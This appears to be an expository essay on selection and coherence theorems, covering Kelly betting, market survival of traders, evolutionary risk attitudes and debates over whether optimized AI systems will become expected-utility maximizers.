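Blume and Easley (1992) gave each trader a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among assets, without assuming that traders maximize anything. If one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth of wealth share whatever happens, that trader ends up with all the wealth. One such rule is to save at the highest rate in the market and divide the savings according to the true probabilities, as a patient trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would. Here too expected-utility maximization is a conclusion about the winner, and other expected-utility maximizers can lose to traders whose rules no rational trader would use. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, adds that if nobody follows the logarithmic rule, the traders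 who prosper most need not be those who predict best.

### Why risk attitudes drop out

Sandroni's model, and a more general one that Blume and Easley published in 2006, assume that every trader maximizes expected utility and chooses how much to save. Both models also assume complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible future event. If traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only traders whose beliefs are or become correct survive, whatever their attitudes to risk.

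Traders keep exchanging claims until neither would gain from giving up consumption after one series of events to get more after another. For Ada and Ben, this means that

(Ben's marginal utility) / (Ada's marginal utility) = K × P_Ada / P_Ben,

where P_Ada and P_Ben are the probabilities that they originally gave to everything that has happened since, and K is a constant that depends on their initial wealth. Marginal utility is the value of a little extra consumption. Since Ada's beliefs are correct, the right-hand side grows without limit. After the 100 days above, it is 35,000 times K. If the economy's total output is bounded, Ada's consumption is too, so her marginal utility can't fall towards zero. Ben's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if his consumption shrinks to nothing.

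The argument assumes only that the utility functions have marginal utility that falls as consumption rises and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The rest of their shape affects how fast Ben disappears, but not whether he does.

The cautious bettor who falls behind the Kelly bettor would survive in this market. If two equally patient traders both have correct beliefs, the ratio of their marginal utilities never changes, so both survive. When total output does not depend on the weather, the price of a claim that pays if it rains approaches the true probability of rain, which leaves no favourable bets. The Kelly bettor's advantage came from odds that stayed favourable however much money she made.

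What the market selects is accuracy together with patience. Suppose a trader multiplies the value of next period's utility by a discount factor β. Blume and Easley define a survival index,

s = ln β − D,

where D measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. It is 0 for Ada and 0.105 for Ben. Every trader whose index is below the highest disappears. If β is 0.88 for Ada and 0.99 for Ben, his index is higher, so he drives her out and the price settles at 0.8.

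Small differences in learning speed also matter. Two equally patient Bayesians may both learn the truth, but the one who has to estimate more unknown quantities learns more slowly and disappears from the market.

These models assume that traders maximize expected utility, but that assumption alone restricts the traders very little. As Blume and Easley point out, any series of forecasts is compatible with Savage's axioms. Comparing expected-utility maximizers with a rival kind of agent is more informative. Blume and Easley describe such a comparison by Scott Condie, who introduced traders that follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's multiple-priors model and so judge each portfolio by the worst case in a set of probability functions.

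If total output is uncertain and the true probabilities lie inside their set, these traders disappear whenever they compete with an expected-utility maximizer who has correct beliefs. A trader who avoids all risk misses the reward for bearing it, and one who bears some risk acts as if she held the most pessimistic probabilities in her set. If total output is certain, she can survive by holding a riskless portfolio. Even when these traders disappear, this is little evidence that the market selects for expected-utility maximization itself, because an expected-utility maximizer with the same pessimistic beliefs would disappear too.

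### Growing economies and missing markets

If output grows without limit, the utility functions that describe traders' risk attitudes again affect who survives. Suppose output grows by 2 per cent a period. One trader has correct beliefs and utility −1/consumption, and the other believes that the chance of rain is 0.5 and has utility √consumption. If their discount factors are equal, the second trader takes over. The first values extra consumption much less once she is rich, so she trades away more of her future wealth to consume early. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy without risk, so the result here depends on willingness to wait.

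The result can fail when markets are incomplete, even if output is bounded. In one of their examples, two traders can save only by buying a single asset. It doubles their money each period, as the accurate trader expects, but the other trader always expects it to triple. Given the traders' discount factor and utility function (proportional to √consumption), each does best by saving a fraction of wealth equal to the expected gross return (2 or 3) divided by 8. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter of her wealth and the optimist saves three eighths of his. Since they earn the same return, the ratio of his wealth to hers rises by half every period, and he ends up with nearly all the wealth.

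The accurate trader could save more, but she would be worse off by her own standards. She can't bet against the optimist in this market. If she could sell him claims that pay only when the asset triples, his error would cost him everything. The result again depends on the utility function, since with logarithmic utility both would save the same fraction whatever return they expected, and his optimism would give him no advantage.

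### Risks that a population shares

In biology, offspring take the place of wealth. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, asks which attitude to risk makes a type of individual multiply fastest. In the simplest version of the model, individuals live for one generation and their offspring inherit their type.

If each individual's luck is independent, the average number of offspring in a large population is close to the expected number, so the type that maximizes expected offspring takes over. Let ψ(x) be the expected number of offspring for an individual who consumes x. The winning type ranks gambles over consumption by the expected value of ψ, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Expected utility maximization is thus a result of selection, and biology determines the utility function.

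But individuals may also share risks, such as a drought. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives the general criterion. If environment s occurs with probability πₛ, and members of a type have mₛ offspring on average in that environment, the type's long-run growth rate is

π₁ ln m₁ + π₂ ln m₂ + … + πₙ ln mₙ.

Individual luck averages out within a generation. Luck shared by a whole generation affects long-run growth through the logarithm of that generation's growth factor, because growth factors multiply across generations, as they do across bets in Kelly's game.

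Suppose an individual can choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Three offspring | One offspring | Who shares the result | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 50% | 50% | Everyone who takes it | √3, or about 1.73 times |
| Independent | 45% | 55% | Nobody | 1.9 times |

The shared gamble gives an individual a higher chance of the larger family, but a type that always chooses the independent gamble will have about 10,000 times as many descendants after 100 generations as a type that always chooses the shared one. Evolution can therefore favour a gamble that is dominated in terms of the individual's own offspring. No utility function that increases with the number of one's own offspring fits that choice.

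Shared risks can also favour random behaviour. Robson takes an example from Theodore Bergstrom about squirrels that store nuts for the winter. Gathering enough for a long winter is dangerous, and only half the squirrels that try it survive until winter. Three quarters survive gathering enough for a short winter, but they starve if the winter is long. If 1 per cent of winters are long, a squirrel that stores little survives with probability 0.74, against 0.5 for one that stores a lot. Yet a type that always stores little will die out in the first long winter. The fastest-growing type stores a lot with probability 0.03, or in general 3p, where p is the probability of a long winter and is at most one third.

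This mixed type does better than either type that always does the same thing. A squirrel that maximized its own expected chance of survival would never store enough for a long winter. If we read the growth criterion as a preference, it ranks a mixture above both of its components, which violates the independence axiom.

Expected utility thus does not describe an individual's choices over its own offspring, but it can describe them if we define the outcomes differently. If the outcome is the growth of the whole type in each environment, the criterion is the expected value of a logarithm. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, claims to prove that populations with any other preference almost certainly disappear relative to one with logarithmic utility. Heller and Nehama mention another description in the literature, in which agents maximize their expected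 *relative* fitness. Both descriptions include what happens to others as well as the individual's own offspring.

### Later work on shared risks

The penalty for shared risk depends on what we compare it with. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) uses continuous time and treats environmental variation as a risk to birth and death rates. Populations then grow as fast under a shared risk as they would at the average rate, and the selected behaviour maximizes expected utility with the same attitude to shared and independent risks. Natural disasters, which reduce the population all at once, still lead to behaviour that does not maximize expected utility.

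*Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) shows that this does not contradict the earlier result. In the table above, the shared gamble multiplies the population by 3 or by 1. In the long run, this is equivalent to growing by √3 in every generation, which corresponds to the average of the two growth *rates*, ln 3 and 0. Robson compares the shared gamble with growth by the average *factor*, 2, which is larger than √3. The difference between shared and independent risks returns in continuous time if individuals have to mature before they can reproduce. In Robson and Samuelson's model, this difference also depends on age, so evolution favours people who seek shared risks to income when young and avoid them when old.

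Selection need not produce a single attitude to risk. Suppose the alternative to the shared gamble is a certain 1.75 offspring. A type grows fastest if about 47 per cent of its members take the gamble, since the others protect it against the bad outcome. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) find that a population can come close to the best possible behaviour if its members have different utility functions, with degrees of risk aversion ranging evenly from none, through that of the Kelly bettor's logarithmic function, to that of the cautious bettor's −1/wealth. Every member of such a population maximizes expected utility, but selection favours no single utility function for all of them.

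## Do selection theorems restate the older results or answer a new question?

The models of betting, markets and evolution specify a process and show which agents survive it. Wald's and Savage's theorems describe no such process, but Wentworth uses the term "selection theorem" for both kinds of result. If he is right, Wald and Savage were already proving selection theorems in the 1940s and 1950s.

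### Two ways to classify the results

Wentworth includes them because selection should favour a strategy over any it dominates. A commenter on *Selection Theorems* argued the converse, that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection.

This definition is broad. *Some existing selection theorems* includes, as a "very weak" example, the equivalence between maximizing utility and compressing information. If each outcome has a code word whose length is a constant minus the outcome's utility, shortening the average code word is the same as raising expected utility. The equivalence involves no agent or process, so we can't infer from it alone what a process will produce.

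On a stricter view, a representation theorem describes an agent with certain preferences, whereas a selection theorem should predict what a process produces. DragonGod's review leans toward this view and proposes "constructor theorems", which derive the properties of an optimized product from the objective, and "artifact theorems", which infer the objective from the product. The product need not be an agent. DragonGod's examples include the human brain, the quicksort algorithm and the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to √2.

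Another commenter, Linda Linsefors, offered a result that starts with a learning process. She and her colleagues studied learning algorithms designed for problems in which only the learner's action matters. They proved results about how these algorithms behave when the payoff also depends on the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions.

Wald's theorem becomes a constructor theorem only when someone names an objective and argues that optimizing for it removes dominated strategies. DragonGod names such an objective, being hard to exploit in an environment that contains other agents, and with it the coherence theorems qualify. DragonGod still thinks they fit few real systems, because they assume preferences that are complete, fixed and independent of how the agent reached its present position.

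The two classifications therefore differ mainly in whether the link from dominance to selection is part of the theorem or a separate premise. An exchange between Wentworth and Rohin Shah beneath the post shows why this matters. Shah had drafted a summary arguing that non-dominated agents can be represented as expected-utility maximizers and that developers will tend to build non-dominated agents, so developers will tend to build expected-utility maximizers. Wentworth accepted this as valid but was more interested in a parallel argument that if evolution selects for non-dominated agents, humans would be expected to maximize expected utility. Humans do not have utility functions, and Wentworth attributed this mismatch to the existing theorems' implicit assumptions, which he thought were too strong for real agents.

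In his revised summary, Shah distinguished the theorem from "something that selects for 'good' agents". He also warned that many coherence arguments assume the agent has no internal state, which is false of humans. He still applied the argument to trained AI systems, until Wentworth pointed out that they often have internal state too. Shah then added the absence of internal state as a condition of his conclusion.

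The combined argument thus gives the wrong answer for humans, but this failure does not show which premise is false. The theorem's assumptions may not fit people, as Wentworth believed, or evolution may have been too weak to remove their incoherence. Treating the theorem and the selection claim as a single result makes it harder to ask which is at fault.

Financial markets raise a similar problem. Wentworth regards them as the standard example of a system that no other strategy dominates, yet a market does not generally behave like one expected-utility maximizer. Its response to an offer depends on an internal state that nobody can bet on, such as how wealth is distributed among the traders. If cautious traders have recently become rich, the price of insurance may rise even though the risks are the same. A market made up entirely of Kelly bettors is an exception, as the prices set by Ada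 and Ben illustrated.

### From dominated to selected against

Suppose one strategy dominates another. A selection process will replace the worse strategy only if the process can reach the better one, if the two perform differently in the environment where selection takes place, and if the improvement justifies the resources it requires.

A process that works by small changes can have difficulty reaching the better strategy. Imagine a trading program that earns $10 a day. Changing either of two parts of its code alone would reduce this to $8, but changing both would raise it to $12 in every kind of market. A process that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at $10. The better strategy must also be possible. In Demski's example, nothing dominated the sure payoff of 2 until the agent could randomize.

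Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concentrates on the other two conditions. He discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with roughly human-level cognitive abilities. He rejects the premise that a money pump exists for every axiom, because nobody has found one for continuity, though he would consider keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. He mainly disputes the claim that AGI will not be exploitable.

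Like Demski, Bales sees no benefit in immunity to a purely hypothetical exploiter. If a system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, an exploiter must know about those preferences, want to take advantage of them and have access to the mineral. Such a person could probably use fraud, threats or superior information instead, which also work against expected-utility maximizers. Bales accepts that an incoherent agent might also lose money through an unlucky series of events, without any exploiter, but he thinks this justifies only a limited immunity.

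He also points to company boards, which often decide by majority vote although they operate under strong competition. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Bales infers that such cycles do little harm in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm, though he does not consider the example decisive. Another explanation is that a board can refuse to reopen settled questions. It then acts like McClennen's resolute agent, so it can keep its cyclic preferences and avoid the loss.

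Becoming coherent also has drawbacks. It takes computation, and developers could put the same effort into other improvements, such as making a system better at financial reasoning. A third drawback arises if AGI designs its own successors. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack one of these, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to get A instead of C, which is a worse outcome by the original system's standards. This gives the original system a reason not to make its successor's preferences transitive, although Omohundro expected self-improving systems to repair such weaknesses.

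Bales concludes that the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits. He estimates neither, so his argument gives more reason to doubt the prediction than to accept the opposite one. He leaves open the weaker claim that optimization will push AGI towards approximate expected-utility maximization, especially in situations that it meets often or that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

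### How strong the pressure is, and whose standards it serves

Grace had argued two years earlier that a pressure of this kind exists, and she describes three ways it could act. An agent can reform its own preferences, the people or procedures that produce it can make it more coherent, and coherent agents can outcompete others. All three can work if coherence makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out.

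In her example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave. If the assistant wants its owner to have both money and gym access, it has a reason to change how it weighs them.

Grace expects such reforms to leave an agent's preferences close to what they were. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start caring about some exact sequence of trades. It will also pursue its goals more effectively, since it no longer works against itself. This is a plausible account of the direction of change, but Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. She observes that humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands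 of years.

Ngo had more fundamental doubts. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, he imagines a writer who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No one could tell whether she had succeeded from the state of the world at a single moment, so her preference must be about the whole course of history. Ngo found no compelling argument that highly optimized agents would care only about states.

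Ngo also saw no principle in the theorems for deciding which details an observer should ignore, such as a traveller's sunburn after a round trip. He therefore proposed that researchers stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead discuss goal-directedness directly. He later lost confidence in the two definitions of coherence he had used but stood by the main argument.

A selection process supplies part of what Ngo found missing, because it determines which details count. Kelly's game ranks bettors by wealth, regardless of their memories. But this standard comes from the process, and the agent may not share it. In another of Grace's examples, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and her AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system's preferences are consistent, but the owner still has a reason to change them, because she and the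 system have together wasted money.

The coherence argument measures losses by the agent's own preferences, but a selection process may use a different standard, as with Dutta and Radner's bankrupt firm. This difference between the two kinds of theorem is deeper than whether they mention a process. The two standards coincide when an agent wants as much as possible of whatever the process rewards. Shah's condition that there be a resource the agent does not value for its own sake would help connect the standards, since wasting such a resource is a loss for almost any goal. Wentworth suggested that theorems by the alignment researcher Alex Turner might identify such resources where there is no money. These theorems show that, in suitable environments, the best strategies for most goals involve similar power-seeking actions.

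### When the best choice is too hard to compute

The better strategy may exist but be too hard for any practical computer to compute. In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) studies a decision-maker who faces many choices at once. He calls her choices tractable if a computer could make them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This excludes only choices that computer scientists believe no algorithm can make in a reasonable time. Camara (2023) explains that tractability concerns what people can do rather than what they will do.

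Suppose an investor has to pick one asset from each of 50 pairs. If her utility is a sum of separate terms,

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is her income from the i-th asset, she can make 50 separate comparisons. But suppose that her utility is the square root of her total income. How much she values one asset now depends on the others she holds, since their returns may rise and fall together. There are more than a quadrillion possible portfolios.

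A problem with many possibilities may still be easy, because a clever method might avoid checking them all. Camara therefore proves hardness by showing that a method that always found the best choice quickly would also quickly solve famous problems that have no known quick solution. He assumes conjectures such as P ≠ NP, roughly the claim that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. If income from every asset counts alike, maximizing expected utility is tractable only when utility is a sum of separate terms. For an investor who cares only about her total income, tractability therefore requires being neutral about risk.

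If the choices do not all count alike, limited interaction between them is possible. A person's needs for sunscreen and a winter coat may both depend on where she lives but be otherwise unrelated. She can work out what she would buy in each place she might live, and then choose a place. Camara proves that expected-utility maximization remains tractable only if interactions are sparse in a precise sense.

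For many other objectives, a decision-maker with limited computing power cannot guarantee herself any fixed fraction of the best achievable payoff if her choices satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Approximation methods that violate the axioms can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as a half or two thirds. The related paper *High Dimensional Decision Theory* adds that, for many utility functions, each algorithm that satisfies the axioms is weakly dominated by one that does not. In these cases, a selection process that removed dominated algorithms would favour violating the axioms, the reverse of what the coherence argument predicts.

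Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Camara for the claim that most utility functions are intractable to maximize coherently. "Most" is informal, since Camara's theorems do not count utility functions, but the tractable ones are a narrow class. The practical importance is less certain, because the hardness results concern the worst cases as problems grow, while a selection process responds to the cases that occur. Bales adds that a system can keep the calculation manageable by describing the world coarsely, though it then misses details. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems might solve all the relevant problems in practice.

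They recommend basing predictions about AI systems on what is economically competitive or evolutionarily successful, rather than on expected utility. This amounts to the stricter idea of a selection theorem, without assuming the result. They cite work showing that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences violate expected utility, and that such preferences can be evolutionarily stable.

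### From a representation to a mechanism

Even if selection produced agents that can be represented as expected-utility maximizers, those agents would not necessarily contain utilities and probabilities. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) examine this gap with a theory of attribution in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They were inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it.

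An observer in their framework knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. The observer imagines an environment for the system and a signal of success that the system may be unable to see. The observer may attribute this environment and goal to the system if its behaviour maximises its chance of succeeding at least once. The imagined environment represents what the system "believes" and need not resemble its actual environment.

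Suppose that at the first step a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. The rooms look the same. Pressing a red button brings success in X, and pressing a blue button brings success in Y. The system should press blue, even though it is probably in X, because a second success in X would add nothing. An observer can explain this in two ways:

- The system is certain that it is in Y. It has updated its beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, whether or not that is true.
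- The system gives X a probability of 0.9, as Bayes' rule requires, but attaches no value to a second success.

Both explanations fit everything the system does. Its behaviour therefore doesn't settle what it believes, or even how its beliefs change.

McGregor and colleagues call their main theorem a representation result "in some loose sense". They prove that a system's behaviour is the *only* best behaviour for some imagined environment and goal if and only if the behaviour is deterministic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey all start with an agent's preferences, but McGregor and colleagues start with behaviour, because preferences can be inferred from choices only if the agent's beliefs are already known. As a result, their representations are much less unique. In the older theorems, the possible representations differ only by fairly simple changes of scale, whereas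 here the permissible attributions can be completely different in character.

They are more cautious about the complete class theorems, which connect a non-dominated rule to a prior over the possible states of nature. Their framework has no obvious counterpart to those states, so they leave the relationship for future work. This matters because Wald's theorem constrains behaviour only once the possible states are fixed, and in their framework the observer is free to imagine them.

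Limited memory causes a further difficulty, because an agent that does as well as its memory permits may lack the representation available for an agent with unlimited memory. Imagine a driver who wants to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The best he can do is turn off with probability ½ at each exit, which gives him a ¼ chance of success. McGregor and colleagues show that in a version of this problem, there is no attribution that updates over time in the way their theory normally guarantees.

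They state that attributing a belief to a system does not imply that the system reasons with it. Grace's case for self-reform needs more than such an attribution. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but only the second couple has a conflict to resolve. Similarly, an agent has a reason to reform itself only if something inside it is in conflict. Grace acknowledges that it is unclear what counts as a preference inside an agent. The theorems she defends don't establish that an agent has one, so self-reform, unlike selection by developers or competitors, depends on a fact about mechanism that the theorems leave open.

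Wentworth hoped that better selection theorems would close the gap. Charlie Steiner, commenting on his post, asked what stopped anyone from modelling human beliefs as statements for one purpose and as probabilities for another. Wentworth replied that the system itself limits the choice. For example, a single estimate with a margin of error badly misdescribes a predictor that expects one of two widely separated results. That is a good reason to reject some descriptions, but several may remain, as the two explanations of the blue button do.

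Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem comes closest to a conclusion about structure. But it assumes that the system is already divided into parts connected in a certain way, and justifies calling one of those parts a model. Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes no such division, but it is compatible with an agent that looks up its actions in a huge table. If many mechanisms produce the same successful behaviour, a theorem about performance can't show which one an agent uses. A further premise about training could show this, for instance that training finds compact mechanisms more easily than huge tables. Even then, the conclusion might hold only for most of the systems that training produces.

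### When agreement counts as confirmation

Wentworth describes the coherence theorems as providing "many paths" to Bayesian expected-utility maximization, and takes the general agreement among selection theorems as a sign of deeper principles. Agreement might support the claim that real agents have the structure on which the theorems agree, though a correctly proved theorem needs no confirmation itself. How much it supports that claim depends partly on whether the newer result could have come out differently.

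Gustafsson's money pump for independence, Hammond's theorem and the argument about appointing successors all depend on ruling out resolute choice. Their agreement therefore adds little, because they are not three independent reasons to expect agents to maximize expected utility.

Robson's model of evolution, by contrast, does not assume that preferences are consistent. It supports expected utility for independent risks but not always for shared ones. Because the model can either support expected utility or not, its support for independent risks is informative.

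A newer theorem can also reach the old conclusion from weaker assumptions, and so apply to more agents. Weakening the assumptions is an improvement only if the conclusion stays the same. Wentworth's argument about trades doesn't assume completeness, but it gives several utility functions instead of one, and he only conjectured the version with *expected* utilities.

The most demanding criterion is that a selection theorem predict something the older theorem does not. Kelly's rule predicts which utility function will describe the winner, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not. Camara's theorem predicts that people will split a large decision into smaller ones and treat each separately, as psychologists and economists have often observed. He set out to understand this habit, so its existence is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. Still, he derived it from a limit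 on computation, without assuming the habit.

By these criteria the newer results differ widely:

| Newer result | New premise | What it adds to the older theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem | Menus come from the agent's situation | An interpretation without trades |
| Wentworth's argument about trades | No profitable cycle of trades | A route to several utility functions |
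| Kelly's rule | Winnings multiply wealth | The winner's utility function |
| Robson's model | Types reproduce at different rates | Cases where expected utility fails |
| Richens and colleagues' theorem | Success at many goals | Probabilities that match the environment |
| Camara's theorems | Limited computing time | Separate decisions, and a reason to violate the axioms |

Von Neumann's independent rediscovery of Ramsey's idea about gambles suggests that the idea is natural, and it would have reassured anybody who doubted the reasoning. But it provides no further evidence that people or machines satisfy the axioms, because both men assumed preferences that were already orderly enough to measure.

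A derivation built on an older theorem provides even less evidence. Suppose somebody assumes that training removes dominated strategies, applies Wald's theorem, and concludes that trained systems act on a prior. The conclusion must agree with Wald's because his theorem is one of its premises. Only the assumption about training needs new evidence, and this agreement doesn't support it.

Richens and colleagues' theorem does better in this respect, because its proof does not use Savage's theorem and assumes success instead of consistency. The two theorems agree on probabilities, which supports attributing them to agents that succeed at many goals. The agreement does not extend to utilities, which only Savage derived.
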